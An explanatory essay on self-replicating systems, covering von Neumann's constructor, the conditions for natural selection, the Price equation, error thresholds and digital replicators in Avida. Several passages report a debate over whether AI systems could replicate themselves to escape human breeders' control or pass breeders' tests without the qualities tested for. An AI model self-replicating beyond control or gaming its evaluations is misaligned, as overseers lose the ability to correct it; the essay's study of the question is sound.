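# Self-replicating systems and whether selection for self-replication is inevitable

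## What is a self-replicating system, and what is claimed about it?

A self-replicating system is one that makes copies of itself. Examples include living things, certain computer programs and, at least in theory, machines that build more machines of their own kind. Since the 1860s, people have worried that if machines reproduce, they may evolve as organisms do, and that evolution may shape them to spread rather than to do what people want. Some writers think this outcome is inevitable, while others think it is unlikely or depends on conditions that people can control.

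A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, whether alone or by using machinery around it. A bacterium copies itself mostly on its own: it takes in food, copies its DNA and splits in two. A virus is little more than genetic material in a protein coat, and it multiplies only inside a cell, whose machinery produces the new viruses. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) count metabolism among the characteristics of life and note that viruses borrow the metabolism of other organisms.

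A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, relies on its host much as the virus does, using the host's processor and electricity. Farmer and Belin recount that in the autumn of 1988 a worm spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and halted computing at many major universities and national laboratories.

The fourth example is a program that prints its own code, which programmers call a quine. An English sentence can work the same way: *Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the same instruction again. But the printed text does nothing until somebody runs it, so a quine depends on its surroundings even more than a virus does. Whoever controls those surroundings therefore has some control over the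 copying.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) requires a self-replicator to be at least a bounded pattern that changes over time and gives rise to any number of copies, each of which goes through the same changes. Spreading alone does not make something a replicator in an interesting sense. The paper's example is red dye, which spreads throughout water but which nobody would call a self-replicating organism.

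### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951) describes the puzzle he began from. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution complexity has even risen. Yet a machine that builds another machine must contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to follow that description. The builder ought therefore to be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation ought to be simpler than the last.

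His answer was a thought experiment. Imagine a reservoir in which parts of about a dozen elementary kinds float in large numbers, and in it a machine with three units. The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies. The copier, B, duplicates any description, much as a device might read a punched tape and punch a second one. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. Write I(X) for the description of some machine X. Then:

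1. C supplies I(X) to A, and A builds X.
2. C supplies the same I(X) to B, and B makes a duplicate of it.
3. C inserts the duplicate into the new X and releases the result.

The three units together form a system, D. When D is given its own description, I(D), A builds a second D, B copies I(D), and C puts the copy inside the new D. The offspring, like the parent, is D with I(D) inside it.

I(D) describes only D, the machine without its description, so the machine doesn't need an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. The copier gives the offspring its description by duplicating I(D) without needing to interpret it. The design depends on using the description both as instructions and as data to be copied. A quine works in the same way, using one phrase first as a command and then as the text in quotation marks. Cells also do this when they read DNA to make proteins and separately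 copy it for their daughters. Cotler and colleagues point out that von Neumann drew the distinction before anyone had discovered the structure of DNA.

The double use also settles what offspring inherit. Suppose an accident lengthens one of the machine's construction arms. The constructor still works from the old description, so the offspring has an arm of the old length, and the change disappears with the machine that underwent it. Suppose instead that an error alters the passage of the description that fixes the length of the arm. The parent, already built, stays as it was. But the constructor gives the offspring a longer arm, the copier duplicates the altered passage along with the rest, and every later generation has both the longer arm and the instructions for making it. (Damage to the copier can have lasting effects too, but only because a faulty copier may garble the description.)

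Von Neumann recognised that most such errors would be fatal, because they would spoil the machinery of reproduction. He therefore described a variant that carries instructions for D plus another device, F. This machine reproduces and also makes F. If an error turns the instructions for F into instructions for a different device, F′, the machine still reproduces and its descendants make F′ instead, so the error is a heritable mutation that isn't fatal. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of the period, *From Idea to Reality*, records that von Neumann set aside trivial cases such as growing crystals, and that his aim was machines with "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" as well as the ability to reproduce.

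He established only that a self-replicating machine was possible in principle. His design did not account for fuel or include a way for the machine to repair itself. His one detailed version was set in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares whose states change depending on those of their neighbours. A single machine with its tape would have filled roughly 200,000 squares, according to *From Idea to Reality*. Nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995.

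The result also does not carry over to every medium with enough computing power. Cotler and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain self-replication. Computing "heads" move along a row of cells and mark the cells they leave, and a head halts when it runs into another's mark. Each head can compute within its own territory, but information cannot pass between heads, so no pattern can keep multiplying.

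### Heredity, fitness and selection

Copying alone changes nothing except numbers. For a population to evolve, the copies have to differ, which is variation, and the differences have to carry over. Heredity is the tendency of copies to resemble what they were copied from more than they resemble the rest of the population. A replicator together with all its descendants forms a lineage. Fitness is the expected number of copies a variant leaves in the next generation in its actual environment; it has nothing to do with strength, intelligence or merit. Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. (The exact conditions under which copying leads to selection are a matter of their own.)

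A small difference in replication rate can be enough for a rare variant to become the majority. Suppose 99 per cent of a population leave 2 copies each per generation, and the other 1 per cent, a variant, leave 2.2. The ratio of the variant to the others grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Ignoring chance, the variant forms the majority after 49 generations, since 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107 and it began outnumbered 99 to 1. No member has to aim at this. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make the same point about AI: systems whose behaviour supports more replication can become more common without any intention to reproduce.

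Optimisation pressure is a systematic push of a population or a design toward higher values of some quantity, in this case the rate of copying. Selection is one source of it. Another is a programmer who rewrites a worm to make it spread faster, and for a long time programmers were the only significant source for such programs. Farmer and Belin observed that the computer viruses of their day fell into clear family trees, but that people had made nearly all the improvements, because random changes to the code almost always broke it.

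In breeding, people decide which variants get copied, while in the wild variants spread by their own success, without anyone choosing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of animal and plant breeders. Farmer and Belin describe a computer example of breeding, Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs". These are branching line figures that grow from a few simple "genes" and reproduce with random mutations. A person picks the figures he or she likes, and only those reproduce. The figures therefore evolve toward that person's taste, and within a few steps they can look like many different organisms.

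In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels apply the distinction to AI. They describe "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry puts great weight on this difference in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He argues that some kind of selection among AI systems is not enough to produce selfish or harmful ones, because the result depends on which traits the selection rewards and on whether people or the systems control the copying. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding does not guarantee safety, since breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. That seems right, but showing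 that breeders make mistakes does not show that their choices don't matter.

Self-replication, which means making another of the same system, is also easy to confuse with self-improvement, which means making a better system or becoming better oneself. A worm can fill a network with identical copies without improving, and a program can improve by rewriting its own code without making any copies. Farmer and Belin expected the two to combine. They called the combination Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that offspring inherit what their parents acquire. In their illustration, a giraffe decides that a longer neck would be useful and engineers its offspring to have one, rather than stretching its own neck. This kind of evolution could be far faster than Darwinian evolution because it would not have to wait for useful changes to arise by chance.

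### Where the claim about machines comes from

The English writer Samuel Butler read *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In 1863, less than four years after the book came out, a Christchurch newspaper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had. He thought usefulness to people played the role for machines that natural selection plays for living things, and that people were producing their own successors by serving their own interests. He wrote that it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the world, and he called for every machine to be destroyed.

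It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, an earlier chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, commentators still disagree over whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticising it. The process in the letter is clearly breeding, in which people build more of the machines that serve them. Butler expected the machines to treat humans kindly, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world. He wavered on that last point, writing first that the reproduction of machines would always remain in human hands, and a little further on that machines might acquire reproductive organs, since human interest lay in that direction.

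Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, took the step to selection in the wild soon afterwards. In a paper read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867 but not published until 1994, he imagined a machine that makes others like itself with slight accidental differences. The machines best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes his conclusion that natural selection "would thus be in full operation".

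The modern form of the claim owes much to Farmer and Belin's 1991 essay in *Artificial Life II*. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and to evolve beyond their original form. They called this "unavoidable" for economic reasons. As an example, they cited a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and build more of themselves, so that an initial 100 metric tons of equipment would bring an almost unlimited return. They also made the more general argument that in any medium able to hold large amounts of specific information, patterns emerge that spread by taking over its resources. They offered this as an impression, supported mainly by the example of computer viruses. Cotler and colleagues' cellular automaton shows that the ability to store and process information is not enough by itself to produce such patterns.

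Farmer and Belin thought the arrival of artificial life was inevitable, but not its character. They wrote that artificial organisms would be shaped by the forces that create them, and might turn out to be a disaster or the most beautiful thing humanity ever made. Their most serious warning was about self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even after agreeing that they should.

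### The claim in four steps

Put together, the argument from replication to self-serving machines has four steps:

1. Replicators appear, whether people build them or they arise unaided.
2. Their copies vary, and some of the variation is heritable and affects how many further copies they leave.
3. The better copiers come to dominate the population.
4. Nothing else outweighs this process or stops it.

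The claim that selection for self-replication is inevitable has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that selection will occur, meaning that variants that leave more copies will tend to become more common. This follows from the first two steps. The strong version is that selection for copying will override every other influence, including designers' intentions, breeders' choices, laws and physical limits. It requires all four steps, and the fourth does not follow from the other three.

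The third step can make the strong version look easier to establish than it is. Fitness counts copies in the actual environment, which includes the breeder if there is one. A docile sheepdog that farmers like to breed from is therefore fit by definition. In a kennel, the better copiers come to dominate, and the result is dogs that suit farmers. The strong conclusion also requires showing that traits which promote copying will win even when they conflict with what people are trying to select. That could happen if replicators escape human control, or if they learn to satisfy the breeder's tests without having the qualities the tests are for. Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour AI systems that help people, provided that people direct their support accurately toward the helpful ones and the systems continue to need it.

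The current dispute over AI is mostly about how close that further condition is to being met. According to the reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, Boudry agrees with them that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They respond that current systems can already copy themselves, and that this gives the systems a way to escape the breeder's control.

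## When does copying lead to natural selection?

Copying leads to selection only under certain conditions. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles and held that a population evolves for as long as they are true of it:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

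Lewontin, a geneticist, later reworded the third principle so that offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait itself, such as height. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why this matters with an example in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, but in the next generation tall and short individuals reproduce equally well. The population has become taller even though nobody has inherited high fitness. The usual list of conditions for natural selection is therefore variation, heredity and differences in reproduction.

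This list leaves out several things that people associate with natural selection. Selection does not require genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would serve as well. It does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Variation need not be random. According to Godfrey-Smith, selection can act on variants that already tend in a useful direction, although it then explains less of the outcome. Copying need not be exact, and how closely offspring must resemble their parents depends on the case.

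### Populations can be more or less Darwinian

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith replaced the checklist of conditions with several scales on which populations can be placed. O'Connor (2012) explains in her review, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, that he thought the standard lists tried both to cover every genuine case of evolution by natural selection and to describe a simple mechanism that reliably produces change. Populations that score high on all the scales are "paradigm" cases, able to evolve new and useful structures. Others are minimal or marginal cases, in which something like selection occurs but builds little.

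He named five scales and called the list incomplete.

| Scale | What it measures | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | How closely offspring resemble their parents | Useful changes decay faster than they build up |
| Abundance of variation (V) | How much members differ | Selection has little to act on |
| Competitive interaction (α) | How far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of others' | Variants grow at different rates without holding each other back |
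| Continuity (C) | Whether small changes in a trait make only small changes in fitness | The population gets stuck on poor arrangements |
| Intrinsic character (S) | How far differences in reproduction depend on members' own features | Luck or location decides who reproduces |

The two bacterial strains in plentiful broth fully meet Lewontin's conditions but score low on competition, which shows how this approach differs from his. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) follows Godfrey-Smith in treating reproductive competition as a core attribute of the paradigm cases.

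A population can also move along the scales. The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled ancestors that competed with one another. They still divide, vary and pass on their DNA, but whether a cell has descendants in the next generation of animals depends mainly on whether it belongs to the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. A skin cell cannot join the germ line by dividing faster. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of evolutionary independence "de-Darwinizing". In a symposium on his book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*), the philosopher Daniel Dennett judged it one of the book's two most valuable ideas. He noted that the process is only partial, since body cells start to compete again in cancer. Replicators inside a larger organisation can thus keep copying themselves while losing most of their capacity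 to evolve independently.

The scales are hard to measure. O'Connor imagines one population in which small changes in a trait always have moderate effects on fitness, and another in which half of the possible changes have no effect and the other half have drastic effects. If the effects are averaged, both populations could get the same score for continuity, though they would evolve very differently. Godfrey-Smith conceded in reply that the scores may have to be as rough as "high" and "low", and that the scheme is an aid to thought. Sceptics about AI risk have since taken up the scheme. It can be used to identify the condition that a population fails to meet, but not to predict how fast the population will change.

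### How a small advantage compounds

Prediction takes stronger assumptions. The simplest model, the replicator dynamics, assumes a large population in which everyone reproduces at the same moment and then dies, every offspring is an exact copy of its single parent, and nobody enters or leaves. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the rule for two types, A and B. If A makes up a fraction p of the population, and members of the two types leave W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> offspring on average, then A's fraction in the next generation is

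p′ = pW<sub>A</sub> / (pW<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)W<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose A multiplies by 1.10 per generation and B by 1.05, and A starts at 1 per cent of the population. After one generation, A makes up 1.047 per cent. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, each generation, and it must grow 99-fold for A to reach half the population. That takes ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 generations. A reaches 99 per cent after about another 99 generations.

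Type B's numbers grow about 125-fold over the first 99 generations, but its share of the population falls because A's numbers grow about 12,500-fold. This result depends on both growth rates holding steady, and the smaller the gap between them, the longer they must hold. If B multiplied by 1.09 per generation instead of 1.05, A would need about 500 generations to reach half the population.

Counting offspring per generation is a sound measure of fitness only if generations take equally long. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but one type does so every day and the other every two days. Both types leave two offspring, so by that count they are equally fit. After ten days, however, the faster type has multiplied 1,024-fold and the slower type 32-fold. When replicators copy themselves at different speeds, fitness has to be measured as a rate over time.

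### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee change when copying is inexact. Suppose a population has two large and two small individuals. The large ones have three offspring in total, two large and one small, and the small ones have only one, which is small. Size varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and the large individuals reproduce more, but the new generation again has two large and two small members. *Evolution and Natural Selection* uses a similar four-member case, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, to illustrate how a bias in inheritance can cancel the effect of selection.

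The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the two effects. The derivation here follows *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012).

Sort the parents into types. For each type, write q for its share of the population, w for its fitness and z for its score on some trait, such as size. Write w̄ and z̄ for the population averages. The offspring of a given type make up a share q′ = qw/w̄ of the next generation. This share goes by parentage: a small offspring of a large parent counts towards the large parent's share. Let Δz be the average difference between a type's offspring and their parents. The change in the population's average score is the new average minus the old one, summed over all types:

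Δz̄ = Σ q′(z + Δz) − Σ qz

Collecting the parts that contain z gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′Δz.

Replacing q′ with qw/w̄ turns this into the usual form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the average of w times z minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when members with higher trait values tend to leave more offspring, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. Dividing it by average fitness gives the selection term, which is the change due to some parents leaving more offspring than others. E is an average over the population, so the transmission term is the average difference between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. In the four-member case, with large scored as 2 and small as 1, the selection term is +0.25 and the transmission term is −0.25.

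The weighting by fitness can matter a great deal. Godfrey-Smith describes six individuals, three short and three tall. Five of them leave one offspring each, identical to the parent. The sixth, which is tall, leaves four tall offspring and three short ones. Tall individuals reproduce more, and tall parents have taller offspring on average, but the population's average height does not change, because the parent with the most offspring is also the only one with any offspring unlike itself.

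The selection term can be positive even when the trait did not help high scorers reproduce. A useless trait can spread by chance or because it happens to accompany a useful one. The equation does not include causation, so Godfrey-Smith adds the requirement that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction.

### Selection can be present and still lose

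A second example shows that the two terms can have opposite signs. Half of a population is helpful, with a helpfulness score of 1 and a fitness of 1.0. The other half is unhelpful, with a score of 0 and a fitness of 1.2. Average fitness is 1.1 and average helpfulness is 0.5.

If all offspring match their parents, the transmission term is zero. The average of fitness times score is 0.5, and the product of the averages is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the covariance is −0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives a selection term of about −0.045. Average helpfulness falls from 0.500 to about 0.455, and if nothing else changes, it keeps falling towards zero.

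Now suppose that some process, such as biased mutation, training or repair by an inspector, turns 10 per cent of the unhelpful variants' offspring into helpful ones. The selection term remains −0.045, and the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about +0.055. Helpfulness rises to about 0.509, even though the unhelpful variants still produce 20 per cent more offspring.

If the calculation is repeated with the same fitness and correction rate, the population settles at 60 per cent helpful. If the process corrected more than one offspring in six, the unhelpful variants would die out, because each would leave 1.2 offspring but fewer than one that remained unhelpful, while each helpful variant leaves one helpful offspring.

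However, the correction must keep working, because a new unhelpful variant whose offspring escaped it would keep its full 20 per cent advantage and take over. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether such variants can arise, which the equation cannot be used to predict.

Martin Nowak, Matthijs van Veelen and others have made the broader criticism that the Price equation is a mathematical tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that he had used the word "tautology" himself, in the harmless sense in which much of mathematics restates one thing in another form. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, concedes that the equation predicts nothing but argues that its value lies in defining selection exactly. Gardner also points out that the equation gives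 no reason to expect the selection term to be larger than the other term. A claim that selection must prevail therefore needs evidence about the sizes of both terms in the case at hand.

Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Frank shows that the transmission term for a group can be expanded into selection and transmission among its members. Lewontin gives an example from the mould *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle in the cell's fluid makes more copies than the normal version, so it becomes more common within cells. But cells that contain only the mutant die. The two kinds of selection balance, so the mutant persists without taking over.

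Even very strong selection at one level can fail to prevail. In evening primroses, pollen carrying one version of a gene fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as pollen carrying the rival version. Without opposing selection, that advantage would cut the rival version to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations. Lewontin concluded that we should see such competition in nature only where selection on whole organisms, or at some higher level, opposes the advantage, because otherwise one version would already have replaced the other.

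### Fisher's theorem

Price's equation works for any trait, including fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely fitness differs across the population. If offspring have exactly the fitness of their parents, the transmission term vanishes, and what remains is

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄.

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. Variance is never negative, so under these assumptions average fitness never falls, and it rises whenever some members are fitter than others. Fisher's version does not divide by average fitness. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that his version holds for continuous growth, but that the division is needed when a population reproduces in discrete generations.

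In the first example, when A and B each make up half the population, average fitness is 1.075 and the theorem gives a rise of about 0.0006 in the next generation. As A takes over, the variance shrinks to zero and average fitness levels off at 1.10. The theorem describes selection among existing types and doesn't cover the arrival of fitter ones. Harris (2026) derives it in the same way in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, before turning to his own model, and notes that without mutation, average fitness climbs only to that of the fittest type present at the start.

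It also assumes an infinitely large population, which *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* lists alongside the absence of mutation. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) adds that each type's fitness must not depend on the make-up of the population, except in special cases. Real populations break all of these assumptions to some degree.

### Copying errors

In the helpfulness example, correction acts like a copying error that turns one in ten of the unhelpful variant's offspring into something else. The variant persists only if its advantage, multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that are true copies, is greater than 1. The chemist Manfred Eigen analysed this kind of limit for self-replicating molecules in 1971.

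Suppose a sequence of L symbols leaves σ times as many copies as its competitors, and each symbol comes out wrong with probability u. A copy is free of errors with probability (1 − u)<sup>L</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−uL</sup> when u is small. The sequence holds its place only if σe<sup>−uL</sup> is greater than 1, which means that

L < ln σ / u.

With a tenfold advantage and one error per 1,000 symbols, the limit is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 symbols. For a sequence of that length, one error per 1,000 is the error threshold, the rate above which selection can no longer keep a successful sequence in the population. Above that rate, the best copier keeps its advantage but loses exact copies to error faster than it can replace them, and the population becomes a mix of mutants. On Godfrey-Smith's scales, this is low fidelity of heredity.

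The formula uses the logarithm of the advantage, so copying accuracy affects the limit far more than the advantage does. Raising the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold doubles the limit to about 4,600 symbols, whereas making copying ten times more accurate raises it to about 23,000. An advantage of 20 per cent, which is large by most standards, would sustain only about 180 symbols at the original error rate. The formula simplifies by treating all the competitors as equally fit and ignoring the rare errors that restore the original sequence.

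Below the threshold, errors can still change which variant wins. If mutation is frequent enough, a variant that copies itself quickly but whose mutated offspring mostly do badly can lose to a slower one whose mutated offspring do nearly as well as their parent. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from treating fitness as height on a landscape where nearby points are similar genotypes, or sets of hereditary instructions. The faster variant is on a tall, narrow peak, and the slower one is on a lower, flatter hill.

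Harris gives a formula for peaks in the shape of a bell curve. The long-run growth rate of a population on such a peak is

λ = f<sub>max</sub> × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]<sup>d/2</sup>,

where f<sub>max</sub> is the height of the peak, d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes can vary, and ν is the square of the ratio between the typical size of a mutation and the width of the peak. Take two dimensions. A peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation has ν = 1 and a growth rate of about 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times wider has ν = 0.01 and a growth rate of about 0.90. Over time the population gathers on the peak that is half as high. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Long-run success thus depends on how well a replicator's altered descendants copy themselves, as well as on how fast the replicator does.

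### Chance in small populations

Fitness is the expected number of copies a replicator leaves, and the actual number varies by chance. For example, a replicator with an even chance of leaving ten copies or none has a fitness of five, though it never leaves exactly five. These chance differences mostly average out in a large population, but in a small one they can determine which replicators spread. Biologists call the resulting change drift.

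In a simple model of ten replicators, one member makes a copy at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a member chosen at random. A single variant with a 5 per cent fitness advantage over the other nine eventually takes over about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a variant with no advantage and about 8 per cent for one with a 5 per cent disadvantage. Selection occurs in this population, but its effect is small, and average fitness can easily fall.

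In a population of 1,000, the disadvantaged variant practically never takes over. But the advantaged one still dies out about 95 times in 100 if it starts as a single copy, because its line usually ends before it is common enough for its advantage to have much effect. The variant in the first example, which took over in 99 generations, avoided this risk because it started as 1 per cent of a large population.

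### When fitness depends on what others do

Natural selection can lower a population's average fitness, even when the population is vast and copying is perfect. Suppose that everyone does better when more members share a resource, but that sharing lowers the sharer's own fitness. A sharer's fitness is 1 + 0.5h, where h is the fraction of the population that shares, and a hoarder's is 1.1 + 0.5h. Hoarders always have the higher fitness, by 0.1, so they take over. As they spread, average fitness falls from nearly 1.5, when almost everyone shares, to 1.1, when no one does, and the population as a whole copies itself more slowly.

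Fisher's theorem still holds here if it is read as describing only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection. When half the population shares, average fitness is 1.3. The spread of hoarders adds about 0.002 to it in one generation, exactly as the theorem requires, but also leaves less for everyone, which lowers it by about 0.010. The net loss is about 0.008. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, also uses selfishness to explain that this is what Fisher meant. Fisher called the rest of the change deterioration of the environment, and other members of the population are part of that environment.

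According to Gardner, biologists first took Fisher's fundamental theorem to mean that populations always improve, then dismissed it when simple models showed average fitness falling, until Price worked out in 1972 what Fisher had proved. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports that mathematical population geneticists now generally accept the theorem as true but doubt its biological significance, because it leaves out part of the change in average fitness. Fisher himself did not expect steady improvement. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, he supposed that gains from selection and losses from a worsening environment would roughly cancel, and he thought the evolution of other organisms probably caused more of those losses than changes in climate did.

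Lewontin thought that selection which depends on the make-up of the population, as it does with hoarding, might even be the norm. Baez proved that the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the mixture of types changes, on a suitable measure of distance. This holds however fitness depends on the numbers of each type. Differences in fitness therefore guarantee that selection will change the population, but they do not guarantee what Baez calls "progress".

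### Is selection a form of optimisation?

Gardner argues that selection for self-replication is inevitable. The part of the change in average fitness that comes from selection is never negative, so selection always favours traits associated with more copying. Over enough time, this can produce organisms that look designed to maximise their own reproduction. Biologists therefore calculate what an ideal organism would do and compare it with what real organisms do. Gardner calls the belief that organisms are perfect an easily refuted caricature of Darwinism.

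Selection is optimisation pressure in the sense that it pushes systematically towards a higher rate of copying. But it acts only on existing variants under current conditions, so it does not necessarily produce the best possible replicator. It also does not maximise the population's average fitness, as the hoarders show, or its prospects of survival. Mutation, correction, drift or selection at another level can also outweigh it. Selection has no foresight. An engineer can accept a worse design today for the sake of a better one next year, but selection can reach a better design through an intermediate one only if the intermediate copies about as well as its competitors or survives by luck.

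Philosophers also disagree about whether to picture selection as a contest between agents, each trying to spread its own copies. Dennett defends this picture as productive and holds that the central question in evolution is who benefits. Godfrey-Smith, replying in the same symposium (Dennett and colleagues), objects that the question presupposes a beneficiary, and takes a counterexample from a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some organisms in the model carry a gene A and others a gene B. Each gene makes its carrier produce a chemical that benefits its neighbours, and producing it lowers the carrier's own fitness. Carrying both genes is fatal. A third type carries neither gene and contributes nothing. If carriers of A mostly meet carriers of B, while the third type meets only its own kind, both A and B spread. Yet the help that carriers of A give never goes to other carriers of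 A, and the same is true of B. Someone who assumed that a gene for helping can spread only if its own copies receive the help would wrongly expect A and B to die out.

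## Do self-replicators appear without being designed?

Selection cannot begin until something copies itself, so the claim that selection for self-replication is inevitable depends on replicators appearing. People can build them, as with the 1988 worm. If they also arose easily on their own, declining to build them would not be enough to prevent selection. Researchers have tested how easily they arise by filling simulated worlds with random numbers or random programs and waiting to see whether replicators appear.

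### Early experiments

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first such experiments in 1953, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues describe his work and repeat some of it in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026). His world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In each generation a number moved by its own value, so a 5 in cell 10 reappeared in cell 15. If cell 15 had held another number in the previous generation, a second copy of the 5 also appeared, displaced from cell 10 by that number. If that number was −3, for example, the second copy appeared in cell 7. When two numbers arrived in the same cell, a further rule changed them into a new number or deleted both.

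A lone number could travel but not multiply, while groups of different numbers settled into patterns that spread along the row. Some patterns repaired themselves after damage, and others were parasites that could multiply only beside a host. Barricelli did not design these patterns, but he built the copying of single numbers into the rules. When the same rules applied everywhere in a world, patterns appeared but did not keep evolving into new forms.

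In *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs*, Koza (1994) began with simple program elements that could only attach themselves to one another, and obtained programs that reproduced alone or in pairs. According to Cotler and colleagues, random search was enough to find replicators among his Lisp programs.

A. N. Pargellis's Amoeba, a system from the 1990s, filled a computer's memory with random machine instructions. He designed the instruction set of a later version, which had 32 kinds of instruction, so that a random sequence would need nine essential instructions to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that replicators appeared with only seven. They formed colonies of about 200 in which neighbours shared the pointers that mark which instruction to run next, so no member needed the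 code to keep its own pointer. If each essential instruction has a one in 32 chance of appearing where it is needed, needing two fewer makes a self-copying sequence about 1,000 times more likely to arise by chance. Estimates that assume a replicator works alone can therefore greatly understate the chance that one will appear.

### Trying every short program

Avida is a simulated world in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Experimenters usually start it, like its forerunner Tierra, with a hand-written replicator. The designers assumed that replicators were too rare to find at random, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015). The standard hand-written replicator had 15 instructions, each drawn from a set of 26. If it had been the only replicator of that length, 1,000 processors each testing a million programs a second would have needed about 50,000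 years to find it.

Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators. The 1,000 processors could have tested that many in one second. Adami and LaBar counted a program as a replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce, because many programs divided into two programs that could not reproduce.

C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all of the roughly 209 billion programs with eight instructions and found 914 that could replicate, or about one in 230 million. There were none with seven instructions, and earlier searches had found none with five or six. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) reports that the same exhaustive search at length nine found 36,171 replicators among 5.43 trillion programs.

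| Program length | Programs tested | Replicators per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | All 8 billion | 0 |
| 8 | All 209 billion | 4.4 |
| 9 | All 5.43 trillion | 6.7 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 57 |

At a density of one in 230 million, a random search has an even chance of success after about 160 million tries and a 99 per cent chance after about a billion. That is little work for a modern computer. The number of possible programs grows 26-fold with every added instruction, yet replicators don't become rarer. Adami and LaBar explain this by separating a program's length from the information it needs in order to copy itself. If N programs of a given length are possible and N<sub>e</sub> of them replicate, the information needed, I, in units of one instruction, is

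I = −log<sub>26</sub>(N<sub>e</sub>/N),

and the chance that a random program replicates is 26<sup>−I</sup>. For the eight-instruction programs I is about 5.9. In other words, finding a replicator is about as hard as getting six particular instructions right, while the rest of the program can vary. A longer program offers more places for the necessary instructions to fall, although it is also likelier to contain something that spoils the copying.

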